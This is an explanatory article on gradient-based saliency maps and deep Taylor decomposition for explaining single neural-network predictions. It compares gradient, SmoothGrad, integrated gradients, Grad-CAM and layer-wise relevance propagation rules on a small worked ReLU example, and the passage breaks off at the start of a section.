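# Gradient saliency and deep Taylor explanations of neural network predictions, and how far they apply beyond the explained input

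## What a heatmap says about a single prediction

Gradient saliency and deep Taylor decomposition are two methods for explaining a single prediction of a trained neural network. Both give each feature of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph, a number for how much it counted in the prediction. For images, researchers usually draw these numbers over the picture as a heatmap. If the network predicts "boat", for example, the pixels most relevant to that prediction are shown in red.

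*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed using the gradient to explain individual decisions of any classifier, and *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to deep image networks. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) later developed deep Taylor decomposition to divide the network's whole output among the pixels. Both methods explain one input at a time. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) briefly raised the separate question of how far such an explanation applies to other inputs.

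### Networks that are linear in pieces

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one or more numbers, called outputs. In image classification, the features are pixel values and each output is a score for one class. An explanation method uses one output, such as the score for "boat", and treats the network as a function f from the features to that score.

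A neural network has layers of units between its input and output. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, u), so a positive sum u passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. A ReLU is active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero. Without the nonlinear function, all the layers together would compute only a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

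The derivative of f with respect to a feature is the rate at which the score changes when that feature alone moves by a tiny amount. If the derivative is 2, raising the feature by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per feature.

As long as the same units in a ReLU network stay active, each active unit passes on its weighted sum and each inactive unit contributes nothing, so the network computes one linear formula plus a constant, and its gradient stays the same. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) defines a linear region as the set of inputs that activate the same units. In its example of three units reading two features, each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and the three lines cut the plane into seven regions, one fewer than the eight possible on-off combinations. The gradient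 usually jumps at the border between two regions, and *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) uses that jump to define the border.

A network with two features and two units is small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

f = h₁ + h₂

The input to explain is x = (2, 1). The first sum is 3, so h₁ = 3. The second is −1, so h₂ = 0, and the score is f = 3. The network's two switching lines, x₂ = 2x₁ and x₂ = x₁, divide the plane into four regions. Later sections apply every method to this network.

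| Active units | Where | Formula for f | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | x₂ < 2x₁ and x₂ ≤ x₁ | 2x₁ − x₂ | (2, −1) |
| h₁ and h₂ | x₁ < x₂ < 2x₁ | x₁ | (1, 0) |
| h₂ only | x₂ > x₁ and x₂ ≥ 2x₁ | x₂ − x₁ | (−1, 1) |
| neither | 2x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ | 0 | (0, 0) |

The input (2, 1) lies in the first region.

### Attributions and local explanations

An attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, for one prediction. A heatmap is an attribution drawn over the input, often with red for features that raise the output and blue for features that lower it. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists "sensitivity map", "pixel attribution map" and "feature relevance" among the names in use for much the same thing.

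Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from interpretability, explanation and causal effects. They treat interpretability as a property of a model, the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure. Explanation is a broader category that includes attribution as well as rules, examples and counterfactuals. Attribution breaks one prediction into contributions from its features. These contributions are not causal effects, because intervening on one feature in the world may change others, and most attribution methods ignore this.

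An attribution is a local explanation, which concerns the model's output for one input, whereas a global explanation concerns its behaviour over all inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe one global method, SAGE, which measures how much each feature contributes to a model's predictive performance across a whole dataset.

Local and global explanations can disagree without either being wrong. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species, using the length and width of petals and sepals. The local explanations indicated that *Iris setosa* was not a versicolor because its petals were too small, and that *Iris virginica* was not because its petals were too large. Averaging over the two species would partly cancel these opposite effects, and a global ranking that reported only "petal size is important" would omit their directions. In the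 two-unit network, the effect of x₂ also varies by region. Raising x₂ lowers the score in one region, leaves it unchanged in the next and raises it in a third.

### Sensitivity and decomposition

A heatmap can show either the sensitivity of a prediction score or its decomposition, and a viewer cannot tell which from the colours. Sensitivity is how the score would change if a feature changed slightly. Decomposition is how much of the score each feature accounts for. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity shows what would make the image more or less a car, while decomposition shows what makes it a car in the first place.

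In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) found high sensitivity on the bare road in a photograph of a scooter on an empty street. The sensitivity map correctly highlights the road, because painting motorbike-like shapes there would raise the network's score for "scooter". But the bare road is not evidence that the photograph shows a scooter, and their decomposition of the same prediction put its scores on the scooter-like parts of the picture.

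The two questions can have different answers even for a linear formula. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An extra dollar returns almost ten times as much in the second investment, so that is the better place for it. But if the person holds $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000, which reverses the ranking even though the formula is the same.

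On the two-unit network at (2, 1), the sensitivities are the derivatives, 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. A natural decomposition uses the terms of the formula 2x₁ − x₂ at that input, which are 4 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. These terms add up to the score, 3. Decomposition methods aim for this property, called conservation. Sensitivities need not add up to the score, and here they add up to 1.

Conservation alone, however, does not make a decomposition meaningful. Montavon and colleagues point out in the deep Taylor paper that a method could spread the score evenly over all pixels, or assign all of it to the first pixel, and conserve it either way. On the example network, those splits are (1.5, 1.5) and (3, 0). They also require every score to be zero or more, assuming that nothing in the input is evidence against the prediction. This rules out (4, −1) but still allows both of the earlier splits. A decomposition's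 meaning therefore has to come from how the method derives it.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that for piecewise linear functions, one heatmap cannot in general serve for both sensitivity and decomposition. For sensitivity, they require the map to stay the same throughout a linear region. For decomposition, they require only that the score can be recovered from the map and the input together. A linear formula in D features has D weights and one constant, but a heatmap has room for only D numbers. If we add a constant 5 to the example network, the score at (2, 1) becomes 8, but the gradient is still (2, −1), and multiplying each derivative by its feature still accounts for only 3. A method that conserves the score has to assign the other 5 to the features. The original network avoids this problem because it has no biases,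 but practical networks have them throughout.

Srinivas and Fleuret also show a problem that conservation can cause, using integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, the baseline. Their function equals 3x₁ + x₂ around both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), so the score is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at both points. Measured from the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the first point and (10, 6) at the second. It ranks x₂ higher at the first point and x₁ higher at the second, although the local formula is the same. The ranking changes because the line from the baseline first crosses an area where the function is x₁ + 3x₂, and this area covers a larger share of the line to the nearer point.

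Which question is better depends on the purpose. Baehrens and colleagues had drug discovery in mind, where chemists need sensitivity to decide how to modify a promising compound. Someone checking whether a classifier relied on the scooter or on the street needs a decomposition. Ancona and colleagues and Srinivas and Fleuret call sensitivity "local attribution" and decomposition "global attribution", although each kind of explanation concerns a single prediction and is therefore local in the ordinary sense.

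### Human precision, effort and coverage

Both questions are about the explained input. Ribeiro and colleagues instead ask whether a person can predict what the model will do, and they name three properties to consider. Coverage is how often people think they can predict the model's behaviour. Precision is how accurate those predictions are, and it is also called human precision to distinguish it from the accuracy of a formula. Effort is the work of interpreting the explanation beforehand or of making predictions with it. If a person studies some explanations, looks at 100 new inputs, predicts the model's behaviour for 40 of them and gets 36 right, the coverage is 40% and the human precision is 90%.

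Coverage in this sense is a belief that may be wrong, so it is clearer to call it perceived coverage. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the share of inputs to which an explanation applies. When perceived coverage is larger than actual coverage, people make confident predictions on inputs where the explanation no longer holds, and their precision falls.

A model simple enough to show in full gives people complete coverage, but it is usually less accurate in domains such as text and images. Local explanations allow the model to stay complex. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, sparse linear approximations and gradients can still have high precision and low effort because they are local in scope, but their coverage is "not explicit, which may lead to human error". For gradients, the paper cites Baehrens and colleagues on explanation vectors and Montavon and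 colleagues on deep Taylor decomposition, so the remark groups a sensitivity method with a decomposition method.

In the example network, neither the gradient (2, −1) nor the decomposition (4, −1) shows where it stops being valid. The score at the explained input is 3. If x₂ is raised from 1 to 1.5, the gradient gives a predicted score of 2.5, which is exactly right. If x₂ is raised to 5, the predicted score is −1, but the true score is 3 again, and the gradient there is (−1, 1), with both signs reversed.

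The claim about precision and effort has much less support. Ribeiro and colleagues make it about gradients but do not test it. Their quantitative experiments compare only LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, with if-then rules called anchors, and they use simulated users. The models explained in those experiments are boosted decision trees, whose output moves in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and would explain nothing. Human effort is also easy to confuse with computation. Simonyan and colleagues need just one backward pass through the network to compute a saliency map, but that is little evidence of how long a person must look at the map before being able to predict anything. With images, it is also not obvious what the person would predict, since scores for the pixels of one photograph do not translate directly into an expectation about another, and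 only tests with people can settle this.

In a ReLU network, the gradient at an input certainly stays valid throughout the linear region containing that input, but this region is probably small. In the digit classifiers that Hanin and Rolnick trained, the distance from an input to the nearest region border was roughly inversely proportional to the number of units.

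## Computing a gradient attribution

Training a neural network requires gradients to adjust each weight according to how the network's error changes with it. A gradient attribution uses the same software to differentiate an output with respect to the input features instead of the weights. The procedure has four steps: choosing the output to explain, running the network forward and backward, reducing the result to one number per pixel or word, and drawing these numbers as a map.

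### Choosing the output

A classifier usually computes a score for each class and then applies a function called softmax, which turns the scores S₁, S₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

An attribution can explain either number. Baehrens and colleagues differentiated the probability, and Simonyan and colleagues the score before softmax. The chain rule connects the two gradients:

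∂P_c/∂xᵢ = P_c × (∂S_c/∂xᵢ − Σₖ Pₖ ∂Sₖ/∂xᵢ)

The term in brackets is the derivative of the class's own score minus a weighted average of the derivatives for all classes. If changing a pixel raises every score equally, the probability therefore stays the same. The gradient of the probability shows which changes would favour "boat" over the other classes, whereas the gradient of the "boat" score shows what would raise that score, whether or not it also raises the others.

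The probability also flattens out as it approaches 0 or 1. Suppose the two-unit network from the previous section is a yes-or-no classifier whose probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + exp(−f)). At the input (2, 1) the score is 3 and the probability is 0.953. The gradient of the score is (2, −1), but the gradient of the probability is only (0.090, −0.045). Baehrens and colleagues note that where the probability is constant, the explanation is zero for every feature.

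Simonyan and colleagues preferred the class score to the probability because lowering the other classes' scores is enough to raise a class's probability. They made this argument about a different task, generating an image that maximises one class, where using the probability gave less distinct pictures. They then used the score for their saliency maps too, and the survey by Sarpong and Commey also defines attributions on the score.

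Some classifiers return only a label, which has no useful derivative. For these, Baehrens and colleagues fitted and differentiated a smooth substitute that estimates class probabilities from nearby training points and the labels the classifier gave them. They used this method to explain a nearest-neighbour classifier of iris flowers, so the accuracy of those explanations depends on how closely the substitute matches the classifier.

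### Running the network forward and backward

The forward pass computes the score and records which units are active. The backward pass starts with the value 1 at the chosen output and works towards the input. It multiplies the value by the weight at each connection, sets it to zero at each inactive ReLU, and adds the values wherever several paths meet.

In the two-unit network, f = h₁ + h₂, so the derivative of f with respect to each unit is 1. At the input (2, 1), this 1 stays at h₁, which is active, and becomes 0 at h₂, which is inactive. Multiplying the 1 at h₁ by its weights, 2 and −1, gives the gradient (2, −1).

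Two related methods change the rule for ReLUs. DeconvNet blocks negative values on the way back but ignores whether the unit was active. In the example, both units then pass back their 1, and the result is (2, −1) + (−1, 1) = (1, 0). x₂ gets a score of 0, although raising it lowers the output at this input. Simonyan and colleagues showed that, apart from this rule, DeconvNet computes essentially the same thing as the gradient. Guided backpropagation passes back only positive values, and only through active units. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) compared maps visually in *SmoothGrad* and found that guided backpropagation drew the sharpest ones, but that it was prone to fail on images with a uniform background and was worst at separating two objects in the same picture.

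### Reducing the scores and drawing the map

A colour pixel has red, green and blue values, and so three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three. For decompositions, Montavon and colleagues recommend adding the three scores, which preserves the total. The results can differ greatly. A pixel with channel scores of 3, −2 and −1 gets 3 under the first rule and 0 under the second. The same choice arises with language models, which read each word or word piece as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so the gradient has one entry for each number. Adding the entries of a decomposition gives one score per word and again preserves the total.

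The next choice is whether to keep the gradient's sign or take its absolute value. Smilkov and colleagues found signed gradients informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, but absolute values gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs. They argue that the sign depends on context, because brightening a ball makes it stand out more if it is white on a dark background but less if it is dark on a light one. A map of absolute values doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would help or hurt the prediction.

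A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. If the colour scale extends to the largest gradient, almost the whole map can look black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile, which makes the map readable but hides differences among the pixels above the cap.

### Gradient, squared gradient and gradient×input

The plain gradient gives feature i the score

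∂f/∂xᵢ

and answers how a small change in that feature would move the output. Its scores have no meaningful total. Squaring them,

(∂f/∂xᵢ)²

discards the direction and leaves only the strength of the reaction. At (2, 1) the squared gradient is (4, 1). Montavon and colleagues point out that these scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, here 5, so they decompose the local variation of the function. The value of the function is 3.

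Gradient×input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature:

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

At (2, 1) this gives (2 × 2, 1 × −1) = (4, −1), the decomposition from the previous section. These scores measure how much each feature contributes under the local linear formula, relative to zero. A feature with the value zero always gets a score of zero, however strongly the network reacts to it. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, with black encoded as 0, where the map can never highlight the ball even if the classifier correctly recognises it. They also warn that multiplying by the image can make a map look sharper simply because the image has sharp edges.

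Montavon and colleagues show that gradient×input adds up to the output for ReLU networks without biases, which are piecewise linear. Sarpong and Commey's statement that this happens only when f is linear is therefore too strict. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the whole input by a positive number t multiplies the output by t. The point εx, for a tiny positive ε, therefore lies in the same linear region as x and has an output close to zero. The linear formula for that region accounts for the entire rise from there to f(x), with no constant left over, but this argument fails if the network has biases.

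### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the input many times, computes a gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results:

(1/n) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + noiseₖ)

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the pixel value range worked well for their image network, though the best level varied between images. Averaging over more than 50 noisy copies of the input brought little visible improvement. The result is the average sensitivity around the input, and its scores don't necessarily add up to the output.

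The noise level σ determines how much of the function around the input affects the explanation. In the example network, with σ = 1 around (2, 1), h₁ is active in 91% of the noisy copies and h₂ in 24%, so the average gradient is 0.91 × (2, −1) + 0.24 × (−1, 1) = (1.58, −0.67). With σ = 0.2, almost every copy stays in the original region, and the average is again (2, −1).

Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average is exactly the gradient of another model, whose output at each point is the average of the original outputs around that point. This no longer holds for versions that take absolute values before averaging. If a derivative is 1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0, which correctly describes a smoothed function that is flat. The absolute average is 1, which measures how steep the original function is, regardless of direction.

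### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages along a line instead of around a point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it for an input x and a baseline x′ as

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point inside the integral moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. For each feature, the method averages the derivative along that line and multiplies the average by the feature's change from baseline to input. The result is how much the feature accounts for the difference in output between the baseline and the input.

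The scores always add up to that difference, f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. This holds because, at each point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ over all features. Integrating this rate gives the total change in output, and each feature's score is its share of the integral. If the output at the baseline is zero, the scores add up to f(x).

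Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with saturation, where a feature has already had its full effect on the output. Their example is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient×input are both 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line from a baseline of 0 to x = 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole output.

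Software approximates the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points. In the saturation example, one step gives 0, five steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), which tests only for numerical error, and using more steps if they do not.

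Completeness, like conservation in general, does not determine how the total is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues consider f = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the entire line from baseline to input. A method that switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, and averages over both orders, gives each feature 0.5. Both attributions satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one of them somewhat subjective. The division also depends on the baseline.

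The scores can still reveal a fault in the network. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, several atoms received identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

At (2, 1), integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives (4, −1), the same as gradient×input. The points on the line from the baseline to the input are (2α, α). The sum inside h₁ is 3α and the sum inside h₂ is −α, so h₁ is active and h₂ is inactive at every point after the start. The gradient at each of these points is (2, −1), and so is the average. With this baseline, the two methods agree for any ReLU network without biases, because shrinking the input towards zero shrinks the sum inside every unit without changing its sign.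 With biases, units can switch on or off along the line, and the two methods can differ, as they do in the saturation example.

### Grad-CAM and the cost of each method

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a late layer of a convolutional network. Such a layer contains feature maps, grids of activations that record where in the image a learned feature occurs. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the class score over all positions in feature map Aₖ to obtain a weight wₖ, and then computes

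max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ)

at each position. The result shows which areas contain late features that raise the score. It does not add up to the output, and the maximum removes all negative evidence. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), late feature maps carry more information about the class than the gradients of single pixels do, but they have a lower resolution, so the heatmap is coarse even after enlargement.

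The methods can highlight different parts of the same picture. The chapter *Saliency Maps* explains a network's prediction of "greyhound" for a photograph of a dog with a book. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the area of the book. Because nobody knows the correct explanation, we can't tell from the pictures alone which map is wrong.

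| Method | Question it answers | What the scores add up to | Backward passes | Scores at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How would a small change move the output? | No meaningful total | 1 | (2, −1) |
| Squared gradient | How strongly does the output react, in either direction? | Squared length of the gradient | 1 | (4, 1) |
| Gradient×input | How much does the feature contribute, counting from zero? | The output, if the network has no biases | 1 | (4, −1) |
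| SmoothGrad | How sensitive is the output on average around this input? | No meaningful total | About 50 | (1.58, −0.67) for σ = 1 |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the difference from the baseline is due to the feature? | Output minus output at the baseline | 20 to 300, sometimes 1,000 | (4, −1) for baseline (0, 0) |
| Grad-CAM | Which areas contain late features that raise the score? | No meaningful total | 1, down to a late layer | Needs feature maps |

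These counts are for one map of one input. Simonyan and colleagues averaged ten maps per image for their published pictures, using cropped and mirrored versions of the image. Smilkov and colleagues also applied SmoothGrad to integrated gradients, which multiplies the two counts, so 50 noisy copies with 50 steps each take 2,500 backward passes.

Methods that cover up parts of the image can require as much computation without using gradients. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a greedy search that adds one region at a time, choosing whichever raises the score most. Ranking 64 regions by trying every remaining one at each step takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 forward passes. Such a search needs only the model's outputs, while gradient methods need access to its weights. Gu and colleagues also object that gradients do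 not directly measure what happens when a region is removed.

### Why raw gradients look noisy

On photographs, a plain gradient map often looks like scattered speckles that only roughly follow the object. The speckles arise even though the gradient is computed exactly, because it describes only a very small neighbourhood of the input and its values can be quite different a short distance away.

Smilkov and colleagues demonstrated this by moving from an image to a slightly noisy copy that looked identical to a person, and recording the derivatives for one pixel's three color channels along the way. The derivatives changed substantially, even though the network classified every image on the path correctly. Large ReLU networks are prone to this because they have many small linear regions, and the gradient can jump at every border between regions. Training doesn't prevent these jumps because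 it optimizes only for correct predictions.

Saturation also leaves gaps in the saliency map, because a pixel that matters a great deal can have a derivative near zero, as in the flat part of the earlier example. Unimportant pixels can then stand out by comparison. SmoothGrad, which helps with jumps in the gradient, doesn't necessarily fill these gaps. At x = 2 in that example, noise with σ = 0.2 almost never reaches the slope, so the averaged gradient stays near zero. Integrated gradients reaches the slope because it starts from the baseline.

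*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) describes the jumps in terms of frequency. Differentiation amplifies rapid changes in a function, and averaging over noise weakens them. Suppose a score contains the ripple 0.01 × sin(1000x). The ripple changes the score by at most 0.01, but its slope reaches 10 and can dominate the gradient. Averaging over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 removes the ripple almost entirely.

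Researchers disagree about whether removing the fluctuations improves the explanation. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that the fluctuations may be "essentially meaningless", but allow that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) treats the fluctuations as artefacts of the network's piecewise linear form, whereas *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that a noisy gradient reflects the network's real reliance on fine detail. According to *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025), a method called FORGrad traces the noise mainly to layers that reduce the image's resolution, and filters it out of each gradient.

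These positions are partly compatible. The ripple is a real property of the function, so a map without it is less accurate about infinitesimal changes. But people looking at a heatmap usually care about changes large enough to see, and a local average often describes the effect of those changes better. The evidence that SmoothGrad finds the right average is weak, though. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images by eye and judged whether the highlights fell on the object. This test favours maps that match human expectations, whether or not the network uses the object.

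Averaging also introduces error, because adding noise to a nearly black or white pixel can push it outside the valid range, where there are no training images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such samples, and puts their contribution as high as 12.6%.

### Training networks to have cleaner gradients

Another approach is to train the network differently. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images also made the maps clearer, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the cleanest results. More recent work uses adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to cause as much error as possible while changing each pixel by no more than a small amount.

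Adversarial training tends to produce sparse gradients, with a few large values and many near zero. In the example network, if an attacker may change each feature by up to 0.1, the most damaging change at (2, 1) lowers x₁ and raises x₂, which reduces the score from 3 to 2.7. This drop is 0.1 times the sum of the absolute derivatives, 2 + 1, so training against such attacks penalises that sum. The gradients (1, 1) and (1.41, 0) have the same length, but their absolute values add up to 2 and 1.41, so the penalty is smaller for the second, sparser gradient.

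Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks. They let the amount of data and the number of units grow while the maximum attack size shrinks at a matching rate. In the limit, training selects an optimal classifier that minimises a combination of its complexity and its average sum of absolute derivatives. The proof uses an objective only loosely equivalent to standard adversarial training, and it does not cover deep networks.

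Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. After the first block of layers, they inserted a step that blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. They compared this with ordinary training and with adversarial training alone on images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNette).

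Adversarial training made the gradient maps sparser. On a scale where 1 means that a single pixel has all the attribution, sparsity rose from 0.54 to 0.74 on the clothing images and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette. The maps also changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the image. However, they became less stable relative to the output, changing more for a given change in the class scores. Smoothing the feature maps reduced this instability and kept the sparsity, but for the plain gradient, instability remained higher than with ordinary training on all three datasets. On the clothing images, it was 11.0 with ordinary training, 13.1 with adversarial training and 11.8 with smoothing added.

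Adversarial training and smoothing made the maps cleaner but lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 89.9% to 80.3% on the clothing images, from 90.9% to 80.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 66.6% on ImageNette. Adversarial training caused most of the loss, though it also made the networks much more resistant to attack. The cleaner maps explain a different network, so a user cannot learn from them why the original one made its predictions.

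Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain gradient maps from all three kinds of network to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each student rated maps for 20 images from 1 to 5, without knowing which network each map came from. The average ratings for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision were 2.08 with ordinary training, 2.99 with adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing added. The averages for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the one from the smoothed network as the most comprehensible.

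The students rated the maps but never had to predict the network's output for another image, so the study provides no estimate of human precision. On the two datasets they saw, the network whose maps they trusted most makes about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images as the one whose maps they trusted least.

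## Computing a deep Taylor explanation layer by layer

Relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network, whereas gradient attribution passes derivatives. Each unit receives part of the score, called its relevance, and divides it among the units that feed into it, until the whole score has reached the input features. Deep Taylor decomposition derives the rules for this division, which researchers had previously set by hand.

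### Relevance propagation with hand-set rules

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed the general method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Relevance passes down the network's connections as messages. A unit's relevance must equal the sum of the messages it receives from above, and the messages it sends down must add up to that same relevance. The relevance in every layer therefore adds up to the output f(x).

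Many rules satisfy these conditions, including some that make little sense. Bach and colleagues give the example of dividing a linear classifier's score among its features in proportion to the absolute size of each term. For the two-unit network at (2, 1), where the terms are 4 and −1, this would give (2.4, 0.6). Every feature then appears to support the prediction, including the one that lowered the score. They consider this unrealistic for many classification problems.

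Their basic rule keeps the signs. Let xᵢ be the value of a feature or lower unit i, wᵢⱼ its weight in unit j, and zⱼ the sum that unit j computes before the ReLU, including the bias. The message from j to i is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

so each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed to the sum. In the two-unit network, h₁ has relevance 3 and h₂ has relevance 0. The features contribute 4 and −1 to the sum of 3 in h₁, and therefore receive 4 and −1. These are also the scores from gradient×input, and *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) notes that the two methods correspond in general. Unlike a gradient, however, the basic rule doesn't require the unit's nonlinear function to have a derivative.

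The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with relevance 1 has contributions of 10 and −9.9, their sum is 0.1 and the messages are 100 and −99. The ε rule adds a small constant ε to the absolute value of this sum before dividing by it. With ε = 0.1, the messages shrink to 50 and −49.5, but they add up to only 0.5, so half the relevance is lost.

The αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately and loses nothing in this way:

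Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α × (xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ(xₖwₖⱼ)⁺ − β × (xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σₖ(xₖwₖⱼ)⁻) × Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Here ⁺ keeps only positive contributions and ⁻ only negative ones. Later papers use this notation, but Bach and colleagues put a plus sign before β and require α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign. With α = 2 and β = 1, the example network's scores are (6, −3). With α = 1 and β = 0, negative contributions drop out and the scores are (3, 0).

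Biases can also absorb relevance. If a unit's inputs contribute 3 and its bias 1, the basic rule passes on only three quarters of the unit's relevance, unless the user spreads the rest over the inputs.

The scores (4, −1), (6, −3) and (3, 0) all add up to 3, so conservation doesn't determine which to choose. Users typically picked the rule and its constants by how good the heatmaps looked. Montavon and colleagues called this choice "mainly heuristic" and set out to derive the rules from a Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a function around a point.

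### Expanding the whole network at once

A first-order Taylor expansion around a reference point x̃ writes the output as

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + remainder

where the derivatives are those at x̃. If x̃ is a root point, meaning that f(x̃) = 0, the first term vanishes. Each feature's score is then its own term in the sum:

Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

A good root point resembles the input but lacks whatever the network detected in it. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building among trees, for which the root point is the same photograph with the building blurred. Only the building's pixels differ between the two pictures, so the trees and sky get a score of zero.

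Such a point is hard to find for a real network. The natural candidate is the root nearest to the input, but finding it takes an iterative search that evaluates the network and its gradient many times and can fail because the problem is not convex. Bach and colleagues also considered searching along the straight line from an image to its closest neighbour in another class, but for photographs, the points on that line are unlikely to look like natural images.

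Even if the search finds a root, that root may not help explain the prediction. In large networks, the nearest root often looks identical to the original image, because a tiny, carefully chosen change is enough to remove the score. The difference x − x̃ is then too small to show which object mattered.

The squared gradient from the previous section is an extreme case of expanding too close to the input. If we take a small step δ against the gradient and expand at the resulting point x̃, each feature's score is δ times its squared derivative. At (2, 1) with δ = 0.01, the scores are (0.04, 0.01), and the method does not distribute the remaining 2.95 of the output, which is f(x̃).

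A separate problem is that there is no obvious way to divide the remainder among the features, because most of its higher-order terms involve several features at once. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the example f = x₁x₂, where the features matter only jointly near the origin. At (2, 3) the output is 6. Expanding at the root (0, 0) gives both features a score of zero and leaves the entire output in the remainder. Expanding at (2, 0) assigns all 6 to x₂, while expanding at (0, 3) assigns all 6 to x₁.

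For a ReLU network without biases, a Taylor expansion at the input shrunk almost to zero has no remainder and gives gradient×input, as explained in the previous section. Samek and colleagues object that this point is usually far from the input, which makes it a poor comparison and causes spurious negative scores. They add that deep networks have noisy gradients, which affect any explanation based on a single expansion.

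### One expansion for each unit

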